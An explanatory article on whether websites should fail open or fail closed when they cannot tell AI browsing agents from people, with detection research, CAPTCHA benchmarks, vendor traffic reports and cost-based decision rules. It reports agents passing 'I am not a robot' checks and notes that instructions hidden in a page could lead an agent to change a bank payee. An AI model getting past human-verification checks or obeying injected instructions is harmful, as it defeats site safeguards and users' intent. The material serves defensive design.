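# Fail-open and fail-closed defaults when systems cannot tell AI agents from human users

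## What do fail-open and fail-closed mean when a user may be an AI agent?

When an access control cannot decide about a request, it can fail open and let the request through, or fail closed and refuse it. This choice dates back at least to the shared computers of the 1960s. AI agents are software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as clicking, buying or running commands, towards a goal a person has set. They have made the choice harder because they use the same accounts and browsers as the people they work for.

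A bank's server might receive a request to change the account number saved for one of a customer's payees, such as a landlord. The request comes through a browser session that the customer logged in to an hour ago. The customer may have typed it, or the customer's agent may have sent it after being told to deal with the new rent details. An attacker's software may also have sent it through a stolen session, so that next month's rent goes to a stranger. All three requests can reach the bank in the same form, and the bank has to decide how to respond.

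On a network, a fail-open system grants access when it is unsure or when a check breaks, and a fail-closed system refuses it. The same terms apply to locks. In a power cut, the electric lock on a fire exit should fail open, because people inside may need to get out, while a bank vault should fail closed and stay locked, because access to the money can wait. Failing open risks false admissions, where the system grants a request it should have refused, and failing closed risks false refusals, where it refuses a request it should have granted. The term "fail-safe" can be confusing because building engineers use it for the fire exit lock, which opens, while in computer security it usually means refusing access.

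The classic statement of the computer-security sense is in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. It lists eight design principles, including "fail-safe defaults", which it credits to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." Nobody has access by default, and the rules list the conditions for granting it. The designers of a large system will have thought too little about some cases, so they will make mistakes. If the rules list who may come in, a mistake tends to shut out somebody with a right to enter, which people notice quickly. A mistake in a list of who must stay out tends to let somebody in, and ordinary use may never reveal it.

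At the bank, a rule of exclusion would be "change the payee unless the request looks like a bot's". If the rule leaves out one kind of bot, that bot gets through, perhaps for months before anyone notices. A rule of permission would be "change the payee only if the customer has just confirmed the new number on a registered phone". If the phone step is faulty, nobody can change a payee, and the bank finds out within hours because customers call the helpline.

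This is a good argument, but it only shows which mistakes get noticed, not which do more harm. Saltzer and Schroeder called their principles warnings, not absolute rules. They also counted it as a security violation when an intruder keeps a legitimate user out, so a system has a security problem if outsiders can cause it to refuse legitimate users. Agents also make mistaken refusals less likely to be noticed, because a customer who gets an error message complains to the bank, while one whose agent reports that it couldn't finish the job may simply blame the agent.

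### What each check assumes about people

The request must pass three checks before it reaches the payee list. Authentication establishes who or what is making the request. Authorization determines what an authenticated party may do. A rate limit caps how many requests one party may make in a given time. Each check can fail open or closed independently, and each is based on its own assumption about human users.

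Authentication systems treat whoever has the secret as the customer. Passwords, security questions, biometric scans and two-factor login all grew out of the idea that "a person was on the other end", as Devin Lynch, a former official at the US Office of the National Cyber Director, put it in CyberScoop's *Everyone’s building AI agents*. An agent that has the password, or is using a session that is already logged in, passes the test without being the customer. Adding more factors may not help. GovCIO Media's *NIST Releases Overhauled Digital Identity Guidelines to Combat Modern Threats* reports a warning from Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that non-human identities may be the next great challenge in the field, and gives multifactor login as an example of what changes when the user is a machine. The usual factors are something you know, have or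 are, but software has no fingerprint, and somebody can copy any secret it holds.

Designers of authorization systems assume that the account holder will use the account's permissions with a person's judgement and at a person's pace. A bank can let customers edit all their payees because customers rarely want to. Gradient's *The Web Is Too Human for Agents* (2026) says that access systems have no concept of an "agent acting on behalf of user X". Gradient invests in companies that sell login tools for agents, so it gains if the problem looks large, but the criticism applies to any system that stores only an account and a list of what the account may do.

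Rate limits are based on how fast people click. One person's login used to mean a few dozen actions a day, but Gradient gives 10,000 tasks a day as an example of the load an agent could put on it. Session timeouts are also based on human behavior, because people walk away from their desks. An "impossible travel" alarm goes off when an account logs in from New York and then from Singapore twenty minutes later, because nobody can travel that fast.

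### Three ways a default takes effect

A system may never check whether its user is an agent. When the bank's server receives the payee change, it confirms that the session is valid and that the account holder may edit payees, then makes the change. Nobody at the bank decided to treat agents as people, but the code has no check that could stop a request because an agent sent it. This is fail-open by omission. It falls far short of another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, "complete mediation", which calls for a check on every access to every object and, they said, requires a foolproof way of identifying the source of each request. It is also the hardest kind of fail-open for the bank to detect. A system that checks for agents can record uncertain cases for review, but this one records only that the customer changed a payee.

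Official standards allow this omission. NIST's current Digital Identity Guidelines, which apply to US federal online services and which private companies may adopt, use "person" for natural persons only. They do not explicitly address authentication between machines, or access to programming interfaces on a user's behalf. A bank could follow them carefully without ever having to consider whether a user is an AI agent. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, is considering a project that would fill part of the gap. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes to work out how access systems can distinguish agent identities from human ones. But the project would start with agents inside a company and leave outside agents from untrusted sources, which are the bank's problem, for later. In November 2026 the NCCoE's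 project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" is the page's term for AI), still gave the project's status as soliciting comments.

Older checks stop some agents by accident. The impossible-travel alarm, which is designed to detect stolen passwords, will catch an agent that logs in from a distant data centre, but it would not catch the same agent running on the customer's own laptop.

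A system may also check whether a user is an agent and get an uncertain result. Some sites compute a bot score, a number for how likely a request is to come from software rather than a person. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 100, and the bank passes anything under 20 and refuses anything over 80. The default is what the bank does with a request in between, such as one that scores 55. If the bank passes it, the bank has failed open. The bank can narrow the uncertain range by moving the cut-offs, but reducing one kind of error increases the other, by an amount that depends on how well the score separates agents from people.

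A step-up check postpones the choice. The bank asks for extra proof only before a risky action, such as a second login factor before the new account number takes effect. The check's value depends on who can pass it. NIST uses the term "authentication intent" for logins that require the user to step in, for instance by pressing a button. This requirement is meant to stop malware on the user's own device from logging in for an attacker without the user's knowledge. A helpful agent on that device is in the same technical position as the malware, even if its task is legitimate. A confirmation button on the web page therefore adds very little, because the agent can click it, whereas a button on a separate physical key has to be pressed by hand. If no proof arrives, the bank is back at its default. It has to keep the old account number in place for the check to have any effect.

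The check may also break. If the scoring service times out or the permissions database goes down, the bank's code has to treat the missing answer as a yes or a no. Unlike an uncertain score of 55, which is at least weak evidence about one request, an outage affects every request at once and provides no information about any of them. An attacker may also be able to cause the outage, for example by flooding the scoring service, and then send the real request while the service is down. A bank can easily be closed when a score is uncertain and open during an outage. For example, it might refuse every request that scores 85 but pass the same requests whenever the scorer is offline, because one team wrote the policy and another wrote the error handling.

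### What the bank sees from each kind of agent

How much the bank could learn by asking depends on where the agent runs.

Some agents run in the user's own browser. Anthropic's Claude for Chrome is a browser extension, and Perplexity's Comet is a browser with a built-in assistant. According to the security paper *Mind the Web* (2025), extension-based agents have direct access to the browser's tabs and open sessions. The digital-rights group EFF filed *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) with Mozilla and others to support Perplexity in a dispute with Amazon. It describes Comet as an ordinary browser on the user's computer, an assistant inside that browser, and AI systems on Perplexity's servers that work out the next action. Only the browser communicates with the website. It sends back the usual login cookie, a string the site issued at login to recognise the user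 later. The brief is advocacy, but Chrome and Firefox also return login cookies this way.

The bank sees the customer's home network address, an ordinary browser name and the customer's own cookie. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) note in *FP-Agent*, a study of seven browsing agents, that the network address and browser name cannot separate such agents from people. That leaves finer signs, such as typing rhythm and mouse movement, for sites that record them. The cookie makes things worse because it is the remembered result of an earlier check, and Saltzer and Schroeder wanted designers to be sceptical of remembered results. If the customer proved who they were at one o'clock, the bank still accepts the cookie as proof at two, even if an agent is now driving the browser.

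Not every agent on the user's machine inherits a login this way. *Mind the Web* distinguishes local agents that open a fresh browser without the user's cookies or saved passwords. Such an agent has to log in, which gives the bank a chance to inspect it. The difference shows up in the cookies that *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) recorded. Browser Use, an open-source agent, had a new cookie identifier on each visit, while the paper has a separate label for tools whose cookies also appear in human visits.

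Other agents run in a cloud browser, on machines belonging to the operator, the company or person that runs the agent. A fully isolated cloud browser cannot reach the cookies, passwords or files on the user's computer, so the user has to log in inside the remote browser or hand over a credential. The bank then sees an unfamiliar device at an unfamiliar address. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the cloud agent Manus reported a Linux machine in 96.6% of its tasks, with its clock on UTC and no installed fonts, and OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent alternated between reporting Linux and reporting a Mac. Presumably few bank customers look like that. But whoever runs the browser can change what it reports. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* recorded that the cloud version of Browser Use identified its browser as Chrome on a Mac. At best, the bank learns that the session is unusual, which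 would also be true, in much the same way, of a thief using a stolen password and a rented server.

An agent can also bypass web pages and use a programming interface (API), through which one program requests data or actions from another. It presents an access token, a string that grants its holder stated permissions, usually for a limited time. The actions or resources the token covers are called its scope. Booth and colleagues consider two standards here, OAuth, which governs how services issue such tokens, and the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI models to outside tools and relies on OAuth for permissions. With an API, the bank knows from the start that it is dealing with software, and it could issue a token that can read the payee list but not change it. However, the token need not show whether the software is an AI agent or an old accounting script, and if it names only the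 customer, the log won't identify the agent, just as it didn't with the cookie.

The bigger weakness is that agents can bypass OAuth, as Gradient points out, by logging in through the same pages as everyone else.

### An agent may have permission and a person may lack it

Even if the bank could recognise every agent perfectly, it would not know whether to change the payee. In a comment to NIST, Pindrop, which sells voice authentication and fraud detection, separated the questions of whether the user is a machine, whether it is a fraudster, and whether it has a valid delegation from an actual customer or employee. The separation is right, although Pindrop has a commercial interest in the third question.

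A bank that refuses all software and admits all people would wrongly block the customer's agent, which has a valid delegation and is doing what the customer asked. It would also wrongly admit a thief who types a new account number by hand on a stolen laptop and a former bookkeeper whose login still works, since both would pass any test for being human. Being software was a poor sign of hostility even before agents became common. Bots commit fraud and send spam, but Wang and colleagues note that they also do essential work such as indexing web pages.

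The bank also cannot see the limits of the permission a customer has given an agent. Suppose a customer authorises an agent to pay the electricity bill. If the agent holds all of the customer's permissions, it can also change the landlord's account number, and instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page may cause it to do so. The session remains valid throughout, even though the customer never authorised that change.

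An agent can have the customer's permission but not the website's. In March 2026 a US district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, finding that Amazon had probably not authorised Comet's access to customer accounts, even if customers had allowed it. Perplexity appealed, and in August, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the appeals court held that it was the user who had "accessed" Amazon.

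## How well can a website tell an AI agent from a person?

A website can only apply a rule about AI agents if it can recognise them. In laboratory tests, researchers have told known agents from people almost perfectly after watching them for a few minutes, but a bank may have only seconds to decide. Detectors trained to separate people from older kinds of bot do much worse at recognising AI agents.

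A high detection rate can also be worthless. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, tested detectors that each used a single feature of a visit. The detector based on the straightness of the pointer's path labelled every visitor an agent, so it caught all the agents but also misidentified every person.

Researchers therefore report both recall and precision. Recall is the share of agents that the detector catches, so low recall means false admissions. Precision is the share of visits labelled "agent" that came from agents, so low precision means that the detector mislabels other visitors, including people. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and a perfect detector scores 1. The pointer detector had a recall of 1, but it labelled every visit "agent". The sample contained equal numbers of people, bots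 and agents, so its precision was one third and its F1 score was 0.5.

### Addresses, names and fingerprints

A site first sees the visitor's network address. Commercial lists record which addresses belong to data centres, where many bots run, and which belong to homes. These lists can't identify agents that connect from their user's home address, and some cloud agents also use addresses that look residential. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* sent six agents to purpose-built websites in early 2026. One such list classed 88% of ChatGPT Agent's addresses as data-centre addresses, but only 2% of those used by Browser Use's standard cloud version, 1% of Skyvern's, and none of those used by agents running on a laptop.

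The IP address works better for detecting some agents in live traffic. DataDome, which sells bot detection, found that 99.3% of a sample of requests from Meta's Muse agent came from cloud and content-delivery networks, according to *AI agent traffic surges as security systems struggle to detect impostors* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The usefulness of an address therefore depends on how the agent's operator routes its traffic.

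A reputable network address can even outweigh clear evidence of automation. In the early 2026 tests, Cloudflare's free bot protection admitted requests from cURL and wget, two simple download programs, even though the requests included the programs' real names. The researchers think this happened because the requests came from a university network.

Each request also carries a "user agent" string (the term predates AI agents), in which the software gives its name, which may be false. *FP-Agent*, by Wang and colleagues, compared seven AI agents with human volunteers and also tested Cloudflare's free tools for blocking AI bots. The tools fully blocked only Manus, and the other six agents finished their tasks. Cloudflare's public directory lists Manus as a verified bot, so the researchers suspect that the tools caught it because it had identified itself. If they are right, sites that block agents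 that identify themselves give operators a reason not to identify them.

Many agents don't identify themselves in a way sites can verify. In a scheme called Web Bot Auth, operators sign their agents' requests with a cryptographic key. ChatGPT Agent signs its requests, but Wang and colleagues report that OpenAI's Atlas browser agent, Browser Use, Comet and Skyvern, four of the seven agents they studied, don't take part. The 2025 AI Agent Index, an academic survey of 30 deployed agents, found that most don't disclose by default that they are AI, to their users or to third parties such as websites.

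If the name doesn't help, a site can look at the browser's fingerprint, a set of details that code on the page can read, such as screen size, fonts, time zone and number of processor cores. The site can also use details of how the browser opens an encrypted connection. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* trained a classifier to identify the source of each visit, using 1,370 visits by the six agents, three older automation tools and people. The classifier was right 60% of the time from the network address alone, 45% from the encryption details, 93% from the browser details and 99.3% from everything together.

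A bank is unlikely to match the study's 99.3%, because the human visits were all made by the researchers themselves, on the same two Linux laptops that ran the local agents. The classifier was therefore not tested on visitors as varied as a bank's customers. Some cloud agents were also easy to identify. ChatGPT Agent, for example, always reported a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels, which no other visitor did.

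An agent on the customer's computer has the customer's screen, fonts and time zone. In *FP-Agent*, a classifier that used only browser fingerprints reached an F1 score of 0.82. The score was not higher largely because Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome looked identical on a Mac. None of the agents shared a fingerprint with a human volunteer, but the volunteers used their own computers and the local agents ran on the researchers' machines. Wang and colleagues warn against concluding that agents and people would not share fingerprints in practice. At the bank, shared fingerprints would be routine, since the customer and the agent may take turns in one browser.

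### Typing, scrolling and mouse movement

Behaviour separates agents from people better than fingerprints do. In *FP-Agent*, 56 students and seven agents booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum on a website that logged every event. The students moved the mouse in continuous curves, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked. The agents also scrolled in jumps. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted their text, while Manus typed it with an average gap of 1.39 milliseconds between keys, far faster than any person.

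Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on these habits, using 1,000 sessions from each agent and 546 from the students. It scored 0.9994 on sessions held back for testing, and adding browser fingerprints raised the score to 1.

However, the classifier had been trained on the same agents doing the same tasks. When the researchers trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, its score using behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. With fingerprints added, the score stayed between 0.93 and 0.97. The classifier also has no category for agents that were not in its training data, and new agents appear all the time.

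Detection also takes time. The score for behaviour alone levelled off after about three minutes, and the combined score after about one. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in *Whose Agent Are You?*. They identified six agents, along with people and ordinary crawlers, with 100% accuracy from full records of each visit, but their F1 score after three requests was only a little over 60%. An agent that goes straight to the bank's payee form might finish before the bank has enough evidence to identify it. The bank could delay the change while it gathers evidence, but this would delay its human customers too.

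A detector also needs a category for agents. Choudhary and colleagues trained four standard classifiers to separate people from ordinary bots, then tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a Chrome browser. One classifier labelled all the agents as bots. The others labelled 30.0%, 34.5% and 39.1% of the agent sessions as human. When the researchers added agents as a third category, three types of classifier identified every agent in all 30 runs and never labelled a person or bot as an agent. They still identified every agent when its pointer followed recorded human movements.

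The giveaway came from Playwright, the automation library that connected Claude to the browser, not from how Claude reasons. Playwright produces clicks without the stream of small movements that a physical mouse sends. Many current agents use Playwright or something similar, so the finding is relevant to them too. The study did not test agents that control a computer in other ways, and according to the paper, detecting some of those would probably require different methods.

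It is disputed whether detection will keep working. *The End of Trust* (Zafar, Nemecek and Ayday, 2026) argues that defenders cannot keep relying on flaws in synthetic behaviour, because the flaws disappear as AI improves. It proposes that security systems judge actions instead of trying to establish who is real. Its main example is an AI that impersonates people who already trust each other, where the flaws would be in writing, voices and faces.

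The argument only partly applies to browser agents. A jumping pointer is a side effect of software design, and better models alone won't remove it. Developers have little reason to fix it until websites start blocking agents because of it. According to Wang and colleagues, the agents they tested, in their standard form, did not try to evade detection. The detection methods' near-perfect scores therefore probably overstate how well they would work once many sites relied on them.

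### Puzzles and "I am not a robot" boxes

A CAPTCHA gives visitors a task meant to be easy for people and hard for software. In July 2025, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, a user posted screenshots of the agent passing one of the best-known kinds, the "I am not a robot" check. The agent ticked Cloudflare's "Verify you are human" box and wrote in its running commentary that this step was necessary to prove it was not a bot.

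The box is the visible part of a check that examines the browser and its behaviour in the background, so the agent had passed a fingerprint test rather than solved a puzzle. In the early 2026 tests in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, however, ChatGPT Agent got stuck on Turnstile, Cloudflare's check of this kind. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer, and Claude for Chrome with the Sonnet 4.5 model got through every defence in the study, including two combinations of several defences.

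Agents have also become much better at solving CAPTCHA puzzles. *Open CaptchaWorld*, a 2025 benchmark, has 225 puzzles of 20 types. People solved 93.3% of them, and the best agent, Browser Use with OpenAI's o3 model, solved 40.0%. Later that year, Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* tested three models on Google's reCAPTCHA v2, which requires users to pick out images. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 60% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%. GPT-5 did much worse because it reasoned for so long that the puzzles timed out. Roundtable sells a rival detection system, so it benefits if CAPTCHAs look weak.

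By June 2026, *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) had tested eight models on ten types of puzzle. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 90%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.8% and GPT-5.4 70%, while the weakest, Qwen-Max, scored 9.4%. The studies used different puzzles, so their figures don't show a single trend, but a website can no longer assume that whoever solves a puzzle is human.

AI models' success depends heavily on the type of puzzle. Four of the eight models in *HLL* transcribed distorted text perfectly, but even Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded only 55.5% of the time when it had to click icons in a given order. *COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one behind *FP-Agent*) found a similar split when it tested seven models on 18 types of puzzle. The models could reliably recognise an animal or an object, but had trouble placing a dot precisely, clicking things in order and adding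 up dice. They often described the right answer and then gave the wrong coordinates. When the researchers rebuilt an animal-recognition puzzle to require precise positions and counting, the best models' success rate fell from over 95% to zero.

Puzzles designed against agents can still work. In *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026), people solved 98.8% of a new set of puzzles, while the best agent, running GPT-5.2, solved 5.9%. Agents' results on commonly used puzzles are more mixed. *Broken Gates* (2026) found that cloud agents could frequently solve image grids and easy to medium puzzles on reCAPTCHA v2 and hCaptcha, but failed some hard hCaptcha puzzles. The agents Manus and BrowserOS often found the puzzle on the page but failed to complete it. Developers have since replaced the models in all these studies with stronger ones, so today's agents would probably solve more of the puzzles.

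A site can also check how the visitor reached the answer. Song and colleagues repeated eight of their puzzle types, also requiring clicks and drags to fit a plausible way of solving the puzzle. Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate dropped from 88.0% to 23.8%, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 45.0%.

These rates are all for a single puzzle, but many sites let visitors try again. If an agent solves a fraction p of puzzles and each attempt is independent, its chance of passing at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a 60% success rate on reCAPTCHA v2, would have a 94% chance of passing within three attempts. Even a 5.9% success rate gives a 46% chance within ten. A hard puzzle therefore needs a strict limit on attempts, which will also lock out some people. *Open CaptchaWorld* reports that people failed about one puzzle in 15.

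### What Cequence saw in live traffic

Laboratory researchers know which visits came from agents because they sent the agents themselves. A company watching live traffic has to infer this, usually from the same behaviour its detector uses, so it cannot easily work out how often it is wrong. The best-documented field reports of 2026 have this problem. They come from Cequence, which sells bot detection and has an interest in making older methods look inadequate.

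*Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that an online marketplace received 414,210 visits in one week of October 2026 under the name of a widely used consumer AI agent. Every visit went to the sign-in page and produced an error. Attackers were testing stolen usernames and passwords in bulk, which is known as credential stuffing. They made about one and a half times as many visits to this marketplace as the total number of genuine agent visits that Cequence counted across five industries that week.

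A rule that admitted visitors by that agent's name would have let the whole attack through to the login page. Cequence's *AI Agent Impersonation* describes another attacker that posed as 32 different AI bots while hunting for credentials. Companies may be too confident that they can spot impostors. Abu-Fadel reports on a survey of 300 leaders at US financial firms, run by Fingerprint, which sells detection tools. While 95% were confident they could tell genuine AI assistants from impostors, only 45% said they were detecting and stopping fake ones in real time.

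On a large telecom carrier's websites, a genuine AI agent looked like a human user. New traffic appeared there the day after a consumer platform launched a personal agent in September 2026. Within three weeks, it grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The visitors signed in, completed multi-factor authentication, reviewed bills, checked whether phones qualified for trade-in and put devices in shopping carts. They all identified themselves as ordinary desktop browsers.

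The speed of a browser update revealed the agent. The carrier's customers took about two weeks to move to the new version, but in this stream of traffic, the share using it rose from almost nothing to about 98% in 48 hours, as would happen if one company updated all its cloud browsers together. Cequence's system scored more than 270,000 of the transactions as automated but not malicious, and the traffic continued under monitoring.

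This is good evidence about the stream as a whole, but it would be little use to the bank. An up-to-date browser does not make a particular visitor suspicious, and the pattern appears only after somebody groups thousands of requests and waits for an update. Multi-factor authentication did not expose the agent either, presumably because customers supplied the codes or approved the logins.

Pogorelec also mentions a 31-day campaign against a global consumer brand, in which Cequence blocked 3.51 million unauthorised login attempts. The campaign was over well before the autumn, since *When AI Agents Become Bots* (Harrell, 2026), an account by Cequence's director of product marketing, dates from June. About 82% of the blocked traffic scored too low for conventional bot detection to catch; Harrell puts the threshold at 50 on a bot-confidence scale. Cequence blocked 3.09 million of the attempts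 because the software posted passwords straight to the login service without first opening a normal browser session and handled cookies differently from people's browsers.

According to Harrell, the traffic grew out of an open-source library that let AI assistants and home-automation systems log in for legitimate users and fetch their data. He calls the access unauthorised because the platform had not approved it, and he argues that intent makes no difference when software logs in at machine speed. The platform did have costs to worry about, and its accounts held health data. But many of the 3.51 million blocks may have stopped software that was doing what a customer had asked. Cequence counted those blocks as successes, though for the customers they would have been false refusals. The 82% figure also covers only traffic that Cequence blocked, so it does not measure how many agents Cequence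 missed or how many people it stopped by mistake.

Rules based on one generation of AI agents go out of date quickly. Harrell states that "AI agents do not run browsers", but the agent at the telecom carrier ran one three months later.

### Which people look like software

When Choudhary and colleagues used three categories, their classifiers never mistook a person for an agent, but they mistook between 0.7% and 1.5% of human sessions for ordinary bots. Suppose a site with these error rates refuses all automated visits to a page behind a login, and such visits make up 1% of the page's traffic. Out of 100,000 visits, it would refuse 1,000 automated ones and between about 700 and 1,500 human ones, so people would account for roughly 40% to 60% of the refusals.

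The average also doesn't show who those people are. An error rate of 0.7% could mean that every customer is refused about once in 140 visits, which is a nuisance, or that the same 0.7% of customers are refused every time, which would shut them out of their bank.

The second possibility is a danger for blind people who use screen readers, programs that read a page aloud. Most of them navigate by keyboard, so they may never move the mouse. Mouse movement was among the strongest signs of a human in *FP-Agent*. Choudhary and colleagues needed only two features to catch every agent, and one was the rate of mouse events. All of the human sessions in their data came from people solving CAPTCHAs with a mouse, with no typing or scrolling. Their classifiers had no examples of a person using only a keyboard, so their error rates don't cover bank customers who navigate this way. Wang and colleagues acknowledge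 that the students in *FP-Agent* were also a narrow group.

The way text is entered can also make a person look like an agent. A password manager fills a box in one step, as some agents do, and dictation software can enter whole phrases at once. People with a tremor or limited use of their hands may rely on either tool.

Puzzles can shut out disabled people. A blind customer cannot solve an image puzzle without an alternative such as audio. The puzzle features that work best against agents, such as requiring precise clicks and checking how the visitor drags an object, also demand good eyesight and steady hands. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* reports a 98.8% success rate for people, but that is an average, so a bank cannot infer from it how its disabled customers would do.

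People behind a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through another company's servers, often share a data-centre address with strangers and bots. They look like Muse or ChatGPT Agent to a site that relies on address lists. Privacy browsers can cause the same problem with fingerprints. Tor Browser hides details such as the user's real time zone and fonts, so its users can look odd in the same way as Manus.

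Combining signals raises average accuracy, but it may not help someone who looks unusual on several of them. A blind customer who uses a VPN and a password manager has a data-centre address, no mouse movement and text that appears all at once. Each extra signal would raise a detector's estimate of the probability that this customer is software.

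## When is it better to admit an unidentified user, and when to refuse?

Whether the bank should refuse a request depends on how likely it is that something is wrong with it, which a detector can estimate, and on how much harm would come from wrongly admitting or wrongly refusing it.

Let p be the probability that a request is unauthorised, A the cost of a false admission and R the cost of a false refusal. If the bank admits the request, it loses A with probability p, so admitting costs pA on average. If it refuses, it loses R whenever the request was legitimate, so refusing costs (1 − p)R on average. Admitting is cheaper when

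pA < (1 − p)R.

Adding pR to both sides gives p(A + R) < R, so the bank should admit when

p < R/(A + R).

In two made-up but plausible examples, the costs of a mistake differ widely. An unwanted view of a public page costs a fraction of a cent in computing, while turning away a real reader loses a few cents of income. When the request is to change a payee, a wrong number can send a month's rent to a thief, while a wrongly refused customer has to phone the helpline.

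| | Reading a page | Changing a payee |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a false admission (A) | $0.001 | $1,000 |
| Cost of a false refusal (R) | $0.05 | $5 |
| Admit if p is below | about 98% | about 0.5% |
| Average cost of admitting at p = 2% | $0.00002 | $20 |
| Average cost of refusing at p = 2% | $0.049 | $4.90 |

The same 2% doubt therefore justifies failing open for the page and failing closed for the payee. A system that never checks for agents admits every request, whatever the value of p. This is nearly right for the page but badly wrong for the payee.

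The rule comes from cost-sensitive classification, the study of decisions in which some errors cost more than others. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out that a bank can rationally refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. In Elkan's example, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one gains $20 because it may prevent more fraud. An approved payment earns the bank 2% if it is legitimate and loses the full amount if it isn't. With those figures, the bank should approve a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is below about 15%, but a $10,000 payment only if that probability is below about 2%.

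European payment law has a similar sliding scale. Banks and other payment providers must normally use strong authentication for electronic payments, usually with two factors, but they may skip it for low-risk payments if their fraud rate is low enough. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets the maximum fraud rate for remote card payments at 0.13% for amounts up to €100, 0.06% up to €250 and 0.01% up to €500. At the top of each band, these limits equal 13, 15 and 5 cents of expected fraud per payment.

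These are fraud rates for a whole provider, though, not probabilities for single payments. The European Banking Authority (EBA) has also confirmed that the rate covers both payments that went through the check and payments that skipped it. A provider's rate may therefore be low because the check works, which makes it a poor measure of the risk of skipping the check.

### Finding p

The bank can't use a bot score as p, because software may be authorised and a person may not be. Suppose 1% of payee changes sent by software are unauthorised, compared with 0.1% of those typed by people. If a request has a 55% chance of coming from software, p is 0.55 × 1% + 0.45 × 0.1%, or about 0.6%. Even if the bank were certain software had sent it, p would be only 1%.

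The bank might instead have a detector that flags 99% of unauthorised requests and passes 99% of legitimate ones. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 payee changes are unauthorised. The detector flags 99 of those, but it also flags 999 of the 99,900 legitimate changes. Only 9% of the flagged requests are unauthorised, because legitimate requests are so much more common.

Overlooking this is called the base-rate fallacy, where the base rate is how common something is before any test. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intruders. Even if a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on only one in 100,000 harmless records, a third of its alarms would be false. At one false alarm per 1,000 harmless records, only about 2% of alarms would be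 real, and Axelsson expected staff to ignore the alarms.

The bank should still refuse the flagged requests, even though 91% of the people refused did nothing wrong, because a p of 9% is far above the payee threshold of 0.5%. If only two changes in 100,000 were unauthorised, p for the same flag would be only 0.2%, and the bank should admit the request. Fraud can be that rare. It made up about 0.002% of the value of payments in the European Economic Area in 2024, according to the *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (EBA, 2025).

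A detector's output also depends on the base rate in its training data. Researchers often train detectors on equal numbers of each class, which makes the rare class look far more common than it is. Elkan gives a formula for correcting this, which is easiest to follow using odds, p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that a request is unauthorised. Suppose a detector trained on half unauthorised and half legitimate requests gives a request a p of 90%, which is odds of 9 to 1. If one request in 1,000 is really unauthorised, the bank multiplies those odds by 1/999, and p falls to about 0.9%. During an attack in which one request in ten is unauthorised, the bank multiplies the original odds by 1/9, and p is 50%.

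A fixed cut-off on the detector's score would treat the quiet day and the attack alike. The correction assumes that the proportion of unauthorised requests has changed but that authorised and unauthorised requests each look the same as before. An attack often involves new software too, so the bank would need fresh data as well as a new base rate.

### Adding a challenge

The bank can put off deciding whether to admit or refuse the user. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out when a recognition system should decline to decide. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, explain that the system should withhold a decision whenever the probability of its most likely answer is below a threshold, which is determined by how bad an error is compared with withholding a decision.

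*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives Chow's rule for two classes. Let p be the probability that a request is unauthorised. If an error has a loss of 1 and withholding a decision has a loss of c, the system should call the request legitimate when p is below c, call it unauthorised when p is above 1 − c, and withhold a decision in between. With c = 0.2, it would withhold a decision when p is between 20% and 80%. Researchers still use Chow's rule as the standard for the best possible policy, as *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) does, but the rule is optimal only if the probabilities are accurate.

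This form of the rule treats both errors as equally bad, which they aren't at the bank. It also doesn't specify what happens to the request before the bank decides. If the bank withholds a decision, the payee stays the same, and a legitimate customer has in effect been refused. A challenge, such as a code sent to the customer's phone, gives that customer a way to complete the request.

Suppose a challenge costs each legitimate user k in time and irritation, and a share q of unauthorised requests pass it. Its average cost is

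(1 − p)k + pqA.

In the payee example, with p = 2% and k = $0.50, a challenge costs $0.49 in legitimate users' time plus $20 × q from unauthorised requests that pass. Admitting would cost $20 and refusing $4.90, so the challenge is cheaper than refusing only if q is below about 0.22. The table also shows how the result changes with p.

| Share of unauthorised requests that pass (q) | Cost of a challenge at p = 2% | Values of p for which a challenge is cheapest |
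|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $2.49 | about 0.06% to 4.3% |
| 0.5 | $10.49 | about 0.1% to 0.9% |
| 0.9 | $18.49 | none |
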